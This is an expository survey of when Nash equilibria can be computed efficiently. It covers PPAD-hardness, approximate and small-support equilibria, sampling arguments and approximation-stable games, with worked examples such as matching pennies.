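# When Nash equilibria are easy to find: stable games, random games and tractable special classes

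## Games, Nash equilibria and why finding one is hard

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player in a game such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in the early 1950s that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, if players may choose at random. Economists use equilibria to explain arms races, auctions and the overuse of common resources, and computer scientists compute them to build programs that play games well. Nash's proof gives no practical method for finding an equilibrium. Despite decades of work, no one has found a fast method that works for every game, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that none exists, even for two players. Equilibria are still easy to find in many kinds of games.

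### Two-player games

In a *bimatrix game*, a row player and a column player choose at the same time, each from $n$ actions called pure strategies. Two $n \times n$ matrices, $A$ and $B$, list the payoffs. If the players pick row $i$ and column $j$, the row player receives $A_{ij}$ and the column player receives $B_{ij}$. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. This loses no generality, because adding a constant to a player's payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the equilibria.

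A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its *support* is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. If the row player uses the mixed strategy $x$ and the column player uses $y$, their expected payoffs are $x^{T}Ay$ and $x^{T}By$, respectively. A *best response* to the opponent's strategy is one that maximizes the player's expected payoff against it. The pair $(x,y)$ is a Nash equilibrium when each strategy is a best response to the other.

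The vector $Ay$ lists the payoff each row earns against $y$, and $x^{T}Ay$ is the average of those payoffs weighted by $x$. This average equals the largest payoff only when all the weight is on rows that earn it. So $x$ is a best response to $y$ exactly when every row in its support earns the maximum against $y$. A player who mixes at equilibrium is therefore indifferent among the strategies in the mix.

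In matching pennies, the standard small example, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match, and the column player wins 1 if they differ.

| Row player's payoff, column player's payoff | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose the column player shows heads with probability $q$. Heads then earns the row player $q$, and tails earns $1-q$. If $q$ exceeds 1/2, the row player's only best response is to always show heads. But the column player's best response to that is to always show tails, so $q$ would have to be 0, a contradiction. The same reasoning excludes $q$ below 1/2, so $q$ must be 1/2 in equilibrium.

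If the row player shows heads with probability $p$, the column player expects to earn $p$ from tails and $1-p$ from heads. The column player is willing to mix evenly only if these are equal, so $p = 1/2$. Matching pennies therefore has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin and each expects to earn 1/2. Each player's probabilities are the ones that make the other player indifferent between heads and tails.

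### The difficulty lies in the supports

The calculation for matching pennies works in general, once someone supplies the supports. Suppose the row player uses rows from a set $S$ and the column player uses columns from a set $T$. The column player's probabilities $y$ then have to satisfy, for some number $v$,

$$(Ay)_i = v \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad (Ay)_i \le v \ \text{ for } i \notin S, \qquad \sum_{j \in T} y_j = 1, \qquad y_j \ge 0,$$

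with $y_j = 0$ outside $T$. The number $v$ is the row player's payoff. A matching set of conditions on $x$ uses the matrix $B$. All of these conditions are linear, so a linear program (the task of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, for which polynomial-time algorithms exist) either finds suitable probabilities or establishes that there are none. This is why Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, calls the two-player search essentially combinatorial, a remark that goes back to the complexity theorist Christos Papadimitriou.

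The obvious algorithm tries every pair of supports and solves a linear program for each. Each player has $2^n - 1$ possible supports, so there are $(2^n-1)^2$ pairs. Matching pennies has nine pairs, and only the one in which both players use both sides of the coin gives an equilibrium. With ten strategies each there are about a million pairs, which a computer can handle easily, but with fifty there are more than $10^{30}$. If some equilibrium has each player using at most $k$ strategies, the search needs to try only about $n^{2k}$ pairs, which is polynomial in $n$ for fixed $k$. Some games have no equilibrium with small supports, however. In Goldberg's generalised matching pennies, the row player wins by naming the same one of $n$ actions as the column player, and in the only equilibrium both players choose uniformly among all $n$.

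The Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 is the classic alternative to trying everything. Each of the $2n$ pure strategies has a label. A row strategy $x$ has the label of every row it leaves unused and every column that is a best response to it, and a column strategy $y$ gets its labels by the same rule with rows and columns swapped. By the indifference fact, $(x,y)$ is an equilibrium exactly when the two together have all $2n$ labels. The algorithm starts at an artificial point where neither player plays anything. This point trivially has every label, and the algorithm drops one of them. It then moves one player's strategy along an edge of a polytope until that strategy picks up a new label. The other player's strategy already has that label, so the algorithm drops it there and moves that strategy, alternating until the label it first dropped returns. If the payoffs have no ties that make the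 next step ambiguous, each corner has one edge forward and one edge back, so the path cannot branch or loop. There are finitely many corners, so the path must end at an equilibrium. It is often short in practice, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games where it takes exponentially many steps whichever label the algorithm drops first.

### Why zero-sum games are easy

In a *zero-sum game* one player's gain is the other's loss, so $A + B = 0$. To see what this buys, add up how much the two players could each gain by deviating from $(x,y)$:

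$$\max_i\,(Ay)_i \;+\; \max_j\,(B^{T}x)_j \;-\; x^{T}(A+B)\,y .$$

This total is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the equilibria, so finding an equilibrium means minimising it. The two maxima are easy to minimise on their own, because each depends on only one player's strategy and a linear program can handle it. The last term makes the problem harder because it multiplies the unknown $x$ by the unknown $y$. This can create local minima that are not equilibria, where a downhill search gets stuck.

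In a zero-sum game the last term vanishes, and the rest splits into two separate linear programs. One finds the column player's strategy $y$ that minimises the most the row player can earn, and the other does the same with the players swapped. The two minimum values sum to zero because an equilibrium exists, so any pair of optimal strategies is an equilibrium, and nobody has to guess a support. Matching pennies with payoffs 0 and 1 can be solved the same way, because the two payoffs always sum to 1, and subtracting 1 from all the column player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum without changing any incentive.

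### PPAD, or the other end of a path

Researchers usually show that a problem is intractable by proving it NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would also solve satisfiability (SAT), the question of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. This method almost certainly fails for finding Nash equilibria in general games, so a proof of hardness needs an unusual tool. Goldberg gives Nimrod Megiddo's argument for why it fails. If a reduction turned each formula into a game, and each equilibrium of the game into the correct answer about the formula, then an equilibrium would be a short, checkable proof that an unsatisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, so NP would equal co-NP, which complexity theorists regard as almost as unlikely as P = NP. The argument depends on the fact that an equilibrium always exists.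 Finding an equilibrium that guarantees a player a certain payoff, which may not exist, is NP-complete.

Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for problems of this kind, where a solution always exists and is easy to check but seems hard to find. He defined it through a problem called End-of-the-Line. The input is two circuits that describe a directed graph whose nodes are all strings of $m$ bits. One circuit computes a proposed successor for each node, and the other computes a proposed predecessor. An arrow runs from $u$ to $w$ when the successor of $u$ is $w$ and the predecessor of $w$ is $u$. Every node thus has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated points. The all-zeros string is the start of a path, and the task is to find any other node where a path starts or stops.

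Such a node must exist, because a path that begins somewhere in a finite graph has to end somewhere. The neighbours of any node are easy to compute, but with $m = 100$ the graph has about $10^{30}$ nodes, and following the path from the all-zeros string may mean visiting a large share of them. A faster method would have to extract information about the whole graph from two arbitrary circuits.

A problem belongs to PPAD if it reduces to End-of-Line in polynomial time, and it is PPAD-complete if End-of-Line also reduces to it. Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game belongs to PPAD because the Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a path from a known start to an unknown end.

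Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-hard, which was surprising because a game is only a table of numbers, with no circuit in it. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) traces the history of the proofs. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved hardness for games with four players, and two teams independently extended the result to three. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two-player (bimatrix) games, which many had expected to be easier. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, so the theorems concern equilibria to within an exponentially small error. In outline, the proofs turn the End-of-Line circuits into a geometric fixed-point problem, then build small games whose equilibrium probabilities carry out arithmetic, so that a large network of them evaluates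 the circuits. Generalised matching pennies helps to reduce this network to a game with few players. Each player represents several parts of the network, and matching pennies forces the player to spread probability almost evenly over them.

PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness. If P equals NP then every PPAD problem is easy, but PPAD could be easy even if P and NP differ. Goldberg, writing in 2011, acknowledges this weakness and adds that only a handful of PPAD-complete problems were then known, against thousands of NP-complete ones. The main reason to believe PPAD is hard is that End-of-Line allows unrestricted circuits, which nobody knows how to analyse efficiently.

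### Settling for approximate equilibria

When an exact equilibrium is too hard to compute, one can look for an approximate one. An *ε-equilibrium* is a pair of mixed strategies in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. A *well-supported ε-equilibrium* satisfies the stricter condition that every pure strategy played with positive probability earns within ε of the best response.

An ε-equilibrium and a well-supported ε-equilibrium can differ a great deal. Suppose that, against the row player's current strategy, the column player would earn 1 from the right column and 0 from the left one, and plays left with probability 0.01. The column player loses only 0.01 on average, which a 0.01-equilibrium allows. But left is in the support and earns 1 less than the best response, so the pair is well-supported only for ε = 1, which every pair satisfies. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed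 that one can compute a well-supported ε-equilibrium from any $\varepsilon^2/8$-equilibrium in polynomial time. The distinction therefore hardly matters when ε shrinks polynomially with $n$. It matters a lot for constant ε, since with this method a well-supported 1/2-equilibrium requires a 1/32-equilibrium to start from.

Algorithms that allow an error ε are classified by their running time. A *PTAS* (polynomial-time approximation scheme) runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε, but the exponent may grow as ε shrinks, as in $n^{1/\varepsilon}$. An *FPTAS* (fully polynomial-time approximation scheme) runs in time polynomial in both the input size and $1/\varepsilon$. *Quasi-polynomial time* means $n$ to a power of $\log n$. For $n = 1000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ steps, which is far too many to be practical but far fewer than $2^{1000}$.

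Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding an ε-equilibrium of a bimatrix game remains PPAD-hard when ε is $1/n^c$ for a suitable constant $c$. An FPTAS would run in polynomial time at that ε, because $1/\varepsilon$ is a polynomial in $n$, so no FPTAS exists unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. They also extended the hardness result to games whose payoffs carry small random noise.

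### What polynomial time can reach

For some constant ε, an ε-equilibrium is easy to find. A three-step algorithm by Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Papadimitriou finds a 1/2-equilibrium. It picks any row $i$, then finds the column player's best response $j$ to $i$ and the row player's best response $k$ to $j$. The column player plays $j$, and the row player plays $i$ and $k$ with probability 1/2 each. Because $k$ is a best response to $j$, the row player can gain by deviating only when playing $i$, and then by at most 1, so the expected gain is at most 1/2. The column player's expected gain is also at most 1/2, since $j$ is already a best response to $i$.

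Later algorithms lowered the guarantee from 1/2 to 0.382 and then 0.364, and in 2007 Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached 0.3393. Their algorithm adjusts the strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains until no small change reduces it further, then constructs better strategies from that point. This remained the best guarantee for fifteen years, until Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Evangelos Markakis refined the method to reach 1/3. The guarantee has not improved since. On some games both algorithms do as badly as their guarantees allow, so a sharper analysis of either could not improve the guarantee.

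*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) lowered the guarantee to about 0.3095, plus an arbitrarily small constant. This is the best polynomial-time guarantee for all bimatrix games as of late 2026. The algorithm keeps the descent but changes how the final strategies are mixed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. For well-supported equilibria, the best guarantee is 1/2, also due to Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, according to *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026). That paper contributes a polynomial-time algorithm for symmetric games, in which the two players are interchangeable. The algorithm achieves a guarantee below 1/3 and gives both players the same strategy.

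Such improvements probably cannot continue all the way to zero, though the evidence is conditional. It rests on *ETH for PPAD*, the conjecture that End-of-Line needs time $2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}$, where $m$ is the size of the two circuits and the tilde allows for factors polynomial in $\log m$. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, under this conjecture, there is a constant $\varepsilon^* > 0$ for which finding an $\varepsilon^*$-equilibrium of a bimatrix game takes time $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$. This rules out a PTAS, which would take only polynomial time. The bound also nearly matches the running time of the known quasi-polynomial algorithm, which searches over strategies with small supports. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that this search remains nearly optimal as $\varepsilon$ shrinks with $n$. Under ETH for PPAD and a companion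 conjecture called PCP for PPAD, no algorithm substantially improves on its exponent of $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$. OpenAI has since proved PCP for PPAD, so ETH for PPAD is the remaining assumption.

Rubinstein's theorem gives no useful value for $\varepsilon^*$, and for two players the difficulty of finding an ε-equilibrium is unknown for ε between $\varepsilon^*$ and 0.3095. The gap closes with more players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves under the same conjecture that, for every fixed ε below 1, there is a constant number of players for which finding an ε-equilibrium is quasi-polynomially hard.

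The conjecture deserves some suspicion now that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), from which it takes its name, has been refuted. Under ETH, 3-SAT, satisfiability for formulas with three variables per clause, needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables for some $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted this in October 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives OpenAI's running time as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to polynomial factors. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) uses the slightly better bound $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to $n$. The saving in the exponent is small, since $\sqrt{\log_2 n}$ is about 4.5 for a million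 variables.

ETH for PPAD is consistent with this, as Deng and colleagues point out, because its tilde already allows savings of that size in the exponent. But the hypothesis is now more vulnerable to refutation. A short formula can express that a given string solves an End-of-Line instance, so a 3-SAT algorithm with running time $2^{O(n^{0.99})}$ would refute ETH for PPAD as well. Rubinstein's bound would then rest on a false assumption. The PPAD-completeness theorems would still hold, since they assume nothing about exponential time.

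These hardness results all concern the worst case. Their proofs construct games whose payoffs encode a circuit, and an algorithm that is fast on every game would have to be fast on those too. Other games may be unable to encode a circuit, or may have a feature that an algorithm can exploit, such as the vanishing product term in zero-sum games. Which properties of a game make an equilibrium easy to find, and how far can each be weakened before the problem becomes hard again?

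## Approximate equilibria that use few strategies

Searching over small supports is fast, but in generalised matching pennies the only exact equilibrium uses every strategy. However, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that every bimatrix game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only about $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ strategies. Searching for such an equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, and for small constant ε nobody has found a substantially faster algorithm that works on every game.

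### The sampling theorem

A mixed strategy is *k-uniform* if it picks uniformly from a list of $k$ pure strategies, possibly with repeats, so a strategy listed three times has probability $3/k$. The theorem is that for any exact equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$, any $\varepsilon > 0$ and every $k \ge 12 \ln n/\varepsilon^2$, there are $k$-uniform strategies $x'$ and $y'$ that form an ε-equilibrium and give each player a payoff within ε of their payoff at $(x^*,y^*)$.

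The proof shows that a random choice of lists works with positive probability, so some choice must work. Draw $k$ rows independently from $x^*$ to get $x'$, and $k$ columns from $y^*$ to get $y'$. For a fixed row $i$, the payoff $(Ay')_i$ is the average of $k$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expected value $(Ay^*)_i$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, puts the probability of an error greater than $\varepsilon/2$ at no more than $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. The same holds for each column's payoff against $x'$. There are $n$ rows and $n$ columns, so the probability that at least one of these $2n$ payoffs is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most

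$$4n\,e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2},$$

which is below 1 once $k > 2\ln(4n)/\varepsilon^2$.

Suppose all $2n$ payoffs are accurate to within $\varepsilon/2$. Every row in the support of $x^*$ earns the maximum, $v$, against $y^*$. The strategy $x'$ uses only rows from that support, so each row it uses earns at least $v - \varepsilon/2$ against $y'$, while no row earns more than $v + \varepsilon/2$. The same argument applies to the column player. The pair $(x',y')$ is therefore a well-supported ε-equilibrium, and each player's payoff is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its value at $(x^*,y^*)$.

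This version of the argument follows Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's *On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium* (2018). Lipton, Markakis and Mehta compared average payoffs instead, which gave the larger constant 12 and an ordinary ε-equilibrium. Ingo Althöfer, and independently Lipton and Neal Young, had already used sampling to find simple strategies in zero-sum games.

The $\log n$ comes from having to rule out $n$ possible deviations for each player. If the players only want to reproduce the payoffs of some equilibrium, and can bind themselves not to deviate, Lipton and colleagues showed that lists of length $5/\varepsilon^2$ are enough for a game of any size. Some special classes also avoid the $\log n$. For sparse games, Siddharth Barman proved a sampling lemma in which the number of samples does not depend on $n$, and games with low-rank payoff matrices have exact equilibria with small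 support.

### What the search costs

The algorithm lists every pair of $k$-uniform strategies and checks each pair against the $2n$ pure deviations. There are

$$\binom{n+k-1}{k}^2 \le n^{2k}$$

pairs, so the running time is $n^{O((\log n)/\varepsilon^2)}$. Because the theorem applies to every exact equilibrium, the search also finds an ε-equilibrium close in payoffs to whichever exact equilibrium one prefers, such as the one with the highest total payoff.

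Searching over such lists is useless for games of ordinary size. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the original constant requires lists of 8,290 strategies, over eight times as many as each player has. Even the smaller bound derived above requires 1,659. There are about $10^{2750}$ pairs of lists of length 8,290 but only about $10^{602}$ pairs of supports, and trying every pair of supports with a linear program finds an exact equilibrium.

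For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the original bound is smaller than $n$ only when $n$ exceeds about 11,200. With a million strategies, the lists have 16,579 entries, under 2% of the number of strategies, and there are still more than $10^{73{,}000}$ pairs of lists. That is far fewer than the $10^{602{,}000}$ pairs of supports, but no computer could check either number of pairs. The theorem matters because of how the running time grows in very large games, and because it separates approximate equilibria from problems that seem to need exponential time.

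### Games that need about log n strategies

One might hope to shorten the lists. Althöfer showed that this is impossible in general, and a simple game shows why. The row player names one of $\ell$ items, and the column player names a set containing half of them. The row player wins 1 if the item is in the set, and otherwise the column player wins 1. The column player has $n = \binom{\ell}{\ell/2}$ strategies, so $\ell$ is slightly larger than $\log_2 n$. (Adding useless rows makes the game square.)

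Suppose the row player uses at most $\ell/2$ items. The column player can then name a set that avoids all of them and win every time. In an ε-equilibrium the column player must earn at least $1-\varepsilon$, which leaves at most ε for the row player. But the row player could earn 1/2 against any opponent by choosing an item uniformly at random, a gain of at least $1/2-\varepsilon$. This gain exceeds ε when $\varepsilon < 1/4$, so in any such equilibrium the row player uses more than $\ell/2$ items. With $\ell = 20$, for example, the column player has 184,756 strategies and the row player needs at least 11 items.

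The payoffs in this game always sum to 1, so linear programming solves it exactly in polynomial time. A game can therefore be easy to solve even when its equilibria have supports too large for a search over small supports to find.

If both players use very few strategies, no ε below 1/2 can be guaranteed. Deng and colleagues credit the argument to Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi. Flip a fair coin for each cell of an $n \times n$ table to decide which player wins 1 there, with the other getting 0. When $n$ is large, it is almost certain that for every set of slightly fewer than $\log_2 n$ columns, some row wins against every column in the set, and likewise with the roles swapped. If both players use supports that small, one of them earns at most 1/2, because their payoffs sum to 1, and could switch to a strategy that always wins. No such pair is therefore an ε-equilibrium for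 any $\varepsilon < 1/2$. The three-step algorithm of Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou finds a 1/2-equilibrium in which one player uses at most two strategies and the other uses one.

Well-supported equilibria are more demanding. *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3* (2013) constructs win-lose games, in which every payoff is 0 or 1, where any well-supported ε-equilibrium with $\varepsilon < 2/3$ needs supports of order at least $\sqrt[3]{\log n}$. It also shows that, for any ε below 1, some win-lose games have no well-supported ε-equilibrium in which both players use at most two strategies. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou had conjectured that every win-lose game has a well-supported 2/3-equilibrium in which each player uses at most three strategies.

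### Why the exponent resists improvement

Support bounds limit only algorithms that search over small supports. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) gives evidence against faster algorithms of any kind by proving a conditional lower bound for constant ε that nearly matches the known upper bound.

A reduction called birthday repetition, which Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had earlier applied to Nash equilibria, shows where the $\log n$ comes from. It starts with a network of small players, $m$ on each side, who each have two actions and interact with at most three players on the other side. The assumption is that finding strategies at which most of the small players are close to a best response takes time about $2^m$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. In the new game, each of two big players names a block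 of $k$ small players on one side and an action for each. A big player then has $N \approx m^k$ strategies, up to constant factors in the exponent, so $\log N$ is roughly $k$.

Two random blocks have about $k^2/m$ links between them, and only those links affect the payoffs that carry information about the network. If $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{m}$, most pairs of blocks have no links between them, and a constant error ε hides this information. With $k \approx \sqrt{m}$, the time $2^m$ becomes $2^{(\log N)^2} = N^{\log N}$.

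When ε shrinks, smaller blocks suffice, because even rare links matter. The blocks need only satisfy $k^2/m \approx \varepsilon$, which gives a lower bound with exponent $(\log N)/\varepsilon$. The sampling search has exponent $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$, so the two exponents differed by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ until September 2026, when Golowich closed the gap by using blocks of unequal size.

In the new construction, one player names blocks of size $h$ and the other names blocks of size $t$, with $t$ much smaller than $h$ and $th \approx m$. Listing all $2^h$ action patterns for a large block would create too many strategies, so Golowich uses only about $2^t$ of them, chosen so that their mixtures can represent any behaviour of the small players on a reduced scale. This multiplies the payoffs by about $t/\sqrt{m}$, whereas two blocks of size $t$ would have multiplied them by $t^2/m$. Taking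 $t \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{m}$ then gives $m \approx (\log N)^2/\varepsilon^2$. Extra strategies let each player punish the other for neglecting some blocks, and let one player punish mixtures that fall outside the reduced scale.

The exact theorem concerns a function $\varepsilon(N)$ that tends to 0 but stays asymptotically larger than $1/\sqrt{N}$. The function must also be easy to compute, never increase, and never drop by more than a constant factor from one $N$ to the next. Under ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD, for every constant $c > 0$, no algorithm finds an $\varepsilon(N)$-equilibrium of every $N \times N$ game with payoffs in $[0,1]$ in time

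$$N^{\left((\log N)/\varepsilon(N)^2\right)^{1-c}} .$$

The restriction to ε above $1/\sqrt{N}$ is natural because below that point the sampling theorem requires more strategies than the game has. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the proof after Golowich asked it to either show that the search is optimal or find a faster algorithm.

PCP for PPAD concerns circuits whose gates only have to work approximately. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) formulates it as the conjecture that finding an assignment remains PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail. The original conjecture also requires a reduction that increases the size of the problem only slightly. A reduction that squared the size would weaken a lower bound of $2^m$ on the running time to $2^{\sqrt{m}}$. OpenAI's proof, dated two weeks after Golowich's paper, includes a reduction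 of the required kind.

### Games with thinly spread equilibria

A faster algorithm therefore has to use some property of the game. One easy case is a game with an equilibrium in which every strategy in the supports has at least some constant probability $\delta$. Each support then contains at most $1/\delta$ strategies, so a search over small supports finds an equilibrium. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that approximate equilibria are also easy to find at the opposite extreme. A game has *δ-small probabilities* if it has an exact equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$ in which no strategy has probability above $1/(\delta n)$. Each player then uses at least $\delta n$ strategies, so a search over small supports cannot find this equilibrium.

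The algorithm draws two lists of $k$ strategies uniformly at random, ignoring the payoffs, and checks whether the corresponding $k$-uniform strategies form an ε-equilibrium. If they do not, it draws new lists.

To see why this works, call a list of rows good if it uses only rows from the support of $x^*$ and gives every column a payoff within $\varepsilon/2$ of its payoff against $x^*$. Define good lists of columns in the same way. By the argument that proves the sampling theorem, any good list of rows forms an ε-equilibrium with any good list of columns. For $k = 4\ln n/\varepsilon^2$, a list drawn from $x^*$ is good with probability at least $1 - 2/n$. The algorithm cannot draw from $x^*$, which it does not know. But any particular list comes up with probability at most $(1/(\delta n))^k$ when drawn from $x^*$, so it takes many different good lists to reach a total of $1-2/n$. There must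 be at least $(1-2/n)(\delta n)^k$ of them among the $n^k$ possible lists. A uniformly random list is therefore good with probability at least $(1-2/n)\,\delta^k$, and both lists are good with probability at least about

$$\delta^{2k} = n^{-8\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2}.$$

For fixed $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, this probability is one over a polynomial in $n$, so the expected number of attempts is polynomial. However, that polynomial is about $n^{555}$ when $\delta = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The same calculation fails for general games because an equilibrium concentrated on a few strategies may have very few good lists.

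The limit on probabilities has to cover every strategy. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou point out that games are essentially as hard as general games if their equilibria only have to give a constant fraction of the strategies probability of order $1/n$ and can concentrate the rest of their weight on a few. This is because each player can start from any equilibrium of any game and switch to uniform play with probability $\varepsilon/5$. The result is still an ε-equilibrium, and it gives every strategy probability at least $\varepsilon/(5n)$.

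### What sampling without looking can achieve

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou call an algorithm *oblivious* if it draws candidate pairs from a fixed distribution and uses the game only to check them. Their algorithm for small-probability games is oblivious, and so is the exhaustive search over $k$-uniform strategies. They proved that no oblivious algorithm is a PTAS for all bimatrix games. With payoffs between −1 and 1, any such algorithm needs at least on the order of $n^{(0.8-34\varepsilon)\log_2 n}$ samples in expectation on some games. The exponent is positive only for ε below about 0.023, so the bound is uninformative for larger ε.

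The proof embeds the item game in a larger one. For each set $S$ of $\ell$ rows, it builds a game in which the rows of $S$ serve as the items and every other row gives the row player a payoff of −1. In any ε-equilibrium of this game, the row player's strategy is within variation distance $4\varepsilon$ of the uniform distribution on $S$. Two sets that differ enough therefore give games with no ε-equilibrium in common. There are on the order of $n^{(0.8-34\varepsilon)\log_2 n}$ sets that differ enough from one another, so any fixed distribution over strategy pairs gives a tiny probability to the ε-equilibria of at least one game.

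An algorithm that reads the payoffs would solve these games quickly, so the lower bound is a reason to examine the payoffs before guessing. The rows outside $S$ are clearly worse than the others. After they are deleted, the payoffs always sum to 1, and a linear program can then find an equilibrium.

### More than two players

The sampling theorem extends to $m$ players, but Lipton and colleagues need lists that grow as $m^2\log n$ for fixed ε. *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games* (Babichenko, 2018) reduces the factor $m^2$ to $m$ with a different proof, which replaces each player with a population of $k$ copies. Each copy plays the original game against the average behaviour of the other populations, so one copy can change anyone else's payoff by at most $1/k$. If all the copies draw their actions from a mixed equilibrium, then with positive probability every copy's action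 is within ε of a best response to the actions the others drew. The proportions in which a population plays its actions form a $k$-uniform strategy for the original player, and together these strategies are an ε-equilibrium.

The counting argument for small probabilities carries over to games with $m$ players. If some equilibrium gives every strategy probability at most $c/n$, then at least a fraction $\tfrac12 c^{-mk}$ of all $k$-uniform profiles are ε-equilibria. Since $k$ is proportional to $\log n$ for fixed $m$ and ε, random sampling again finds an ε-equilibrium in polynomial time. But the degree of the polynomial grows with $m^2$, so the result is useful only for a fixed number of players.

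*Simple approximate equilibria in large games* shortens the lists further, to order $\log m + \log n$ for fixed ε. It also shows that random sampling finds an approximate equilibrium faster when the game has an exact equilibrium with higher entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. Small-probability games have an equilibrium with nearly the maximum entropy, because a limit of $c/n$ on every probability keeps each player's entropy within $\ln c$ of the maximum, $\ln n$.

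## Games in which every approximate equilibrium is close to an exact one

At an ε-equilibrium neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, but the strategies can be very different from those of any exact equilibrium. This matters when the equilibrium is used to predict how people will play. If both players choose their first strategy at the only exact equilibrium, an ε-equilibrium in which both choose their second is a poor forecast, however small ε is. In *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2010) studied games in which every ε-equilibrium is close to an exact one, and found that approximate equilibria are also easier to find in them.

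### The definition

The *variation distance* between two mixed strategies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one strategy into the other. The distance between two strategy pairs is the larger of the two players' variation distances. A game is *(ε,Δ)-approximation-stable* if every ε-equilibrium is within distance Δ of an exact equilibrium.

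Awasthi and colleagues require every ε-equilibrium to lie within distance Δ of the same exact equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$. Balcan and Braverman (2017), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games*, call this the strong version, which is the one used below. A smaller Δ makes the condition stronger, and every game satisfies it with Δ = 1. The theorems of Awasthi and colleagues also cover some games with several equilibria, provided that at every strategy pair exactly Δ away from any equilibrium, at least one player can gain ε or more by changing strategy.

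Balcan, Avrim Blum and Anupam Gupta introduced the idea in 2009 for clustering, the task of sorting data points into groups. *Why Do We Want a Good Ratio Anyway?* (Blum, 2011) illustrates it with grouping proteins by function. A standard method looks for the $k$ groups that minimise the total distance from each protein to the centre of its group. The biologist wants the true grouping and uses the total only as a proxy, so minimising it approximately is useful only if every near-optimal grouping is close to the true one. This assumption also makes the task easier. Finding a grouping whose total is within 10% of the smallest is NP-hard in general, but if every such grouping is close to the true one, an efficient algorithm can find one close to the true grouping, though its total may not be within 10% of the smallest.

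### Two small games

In matching pennies, suppose the row player shows heads with probability $1/2 + a$ and the column player with probability $1/2 + b$. The row player earns $1/2 + 2ab$, and could earn $1/2 + |b|$ by always showing the column player's likelier side. A player's *regret* is this difference, the most the player could gain by deviating. The regrets are

$$|b| - 2ab \ \text{ for the row player}, \qquad |a| + 2ab \ \text{ for the column player},$$

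and they sum to $|a|+|b|$. In an ε-equilibrium neither regret exceeds ε, so $|a|+|b| \le 2\varepsilon$ and both players are within 2ε of the even mix. Matching pennies is therefore (ε,2ε)-approximation-stable for every ε.

The 2ε bound is loose. Awasthi and colleagues calculated that at distance Δ from the even mix, one or both players have a regret of at least $\Delta(1+2\Delta)/(1+4\Delta)$, so the tightest bound on the distance is only slightly larger than ε. For Δ = 0.1 the smallest possible regret is about 0.086, reached when the row player plays heads 60% of the time and the column player about 43%.

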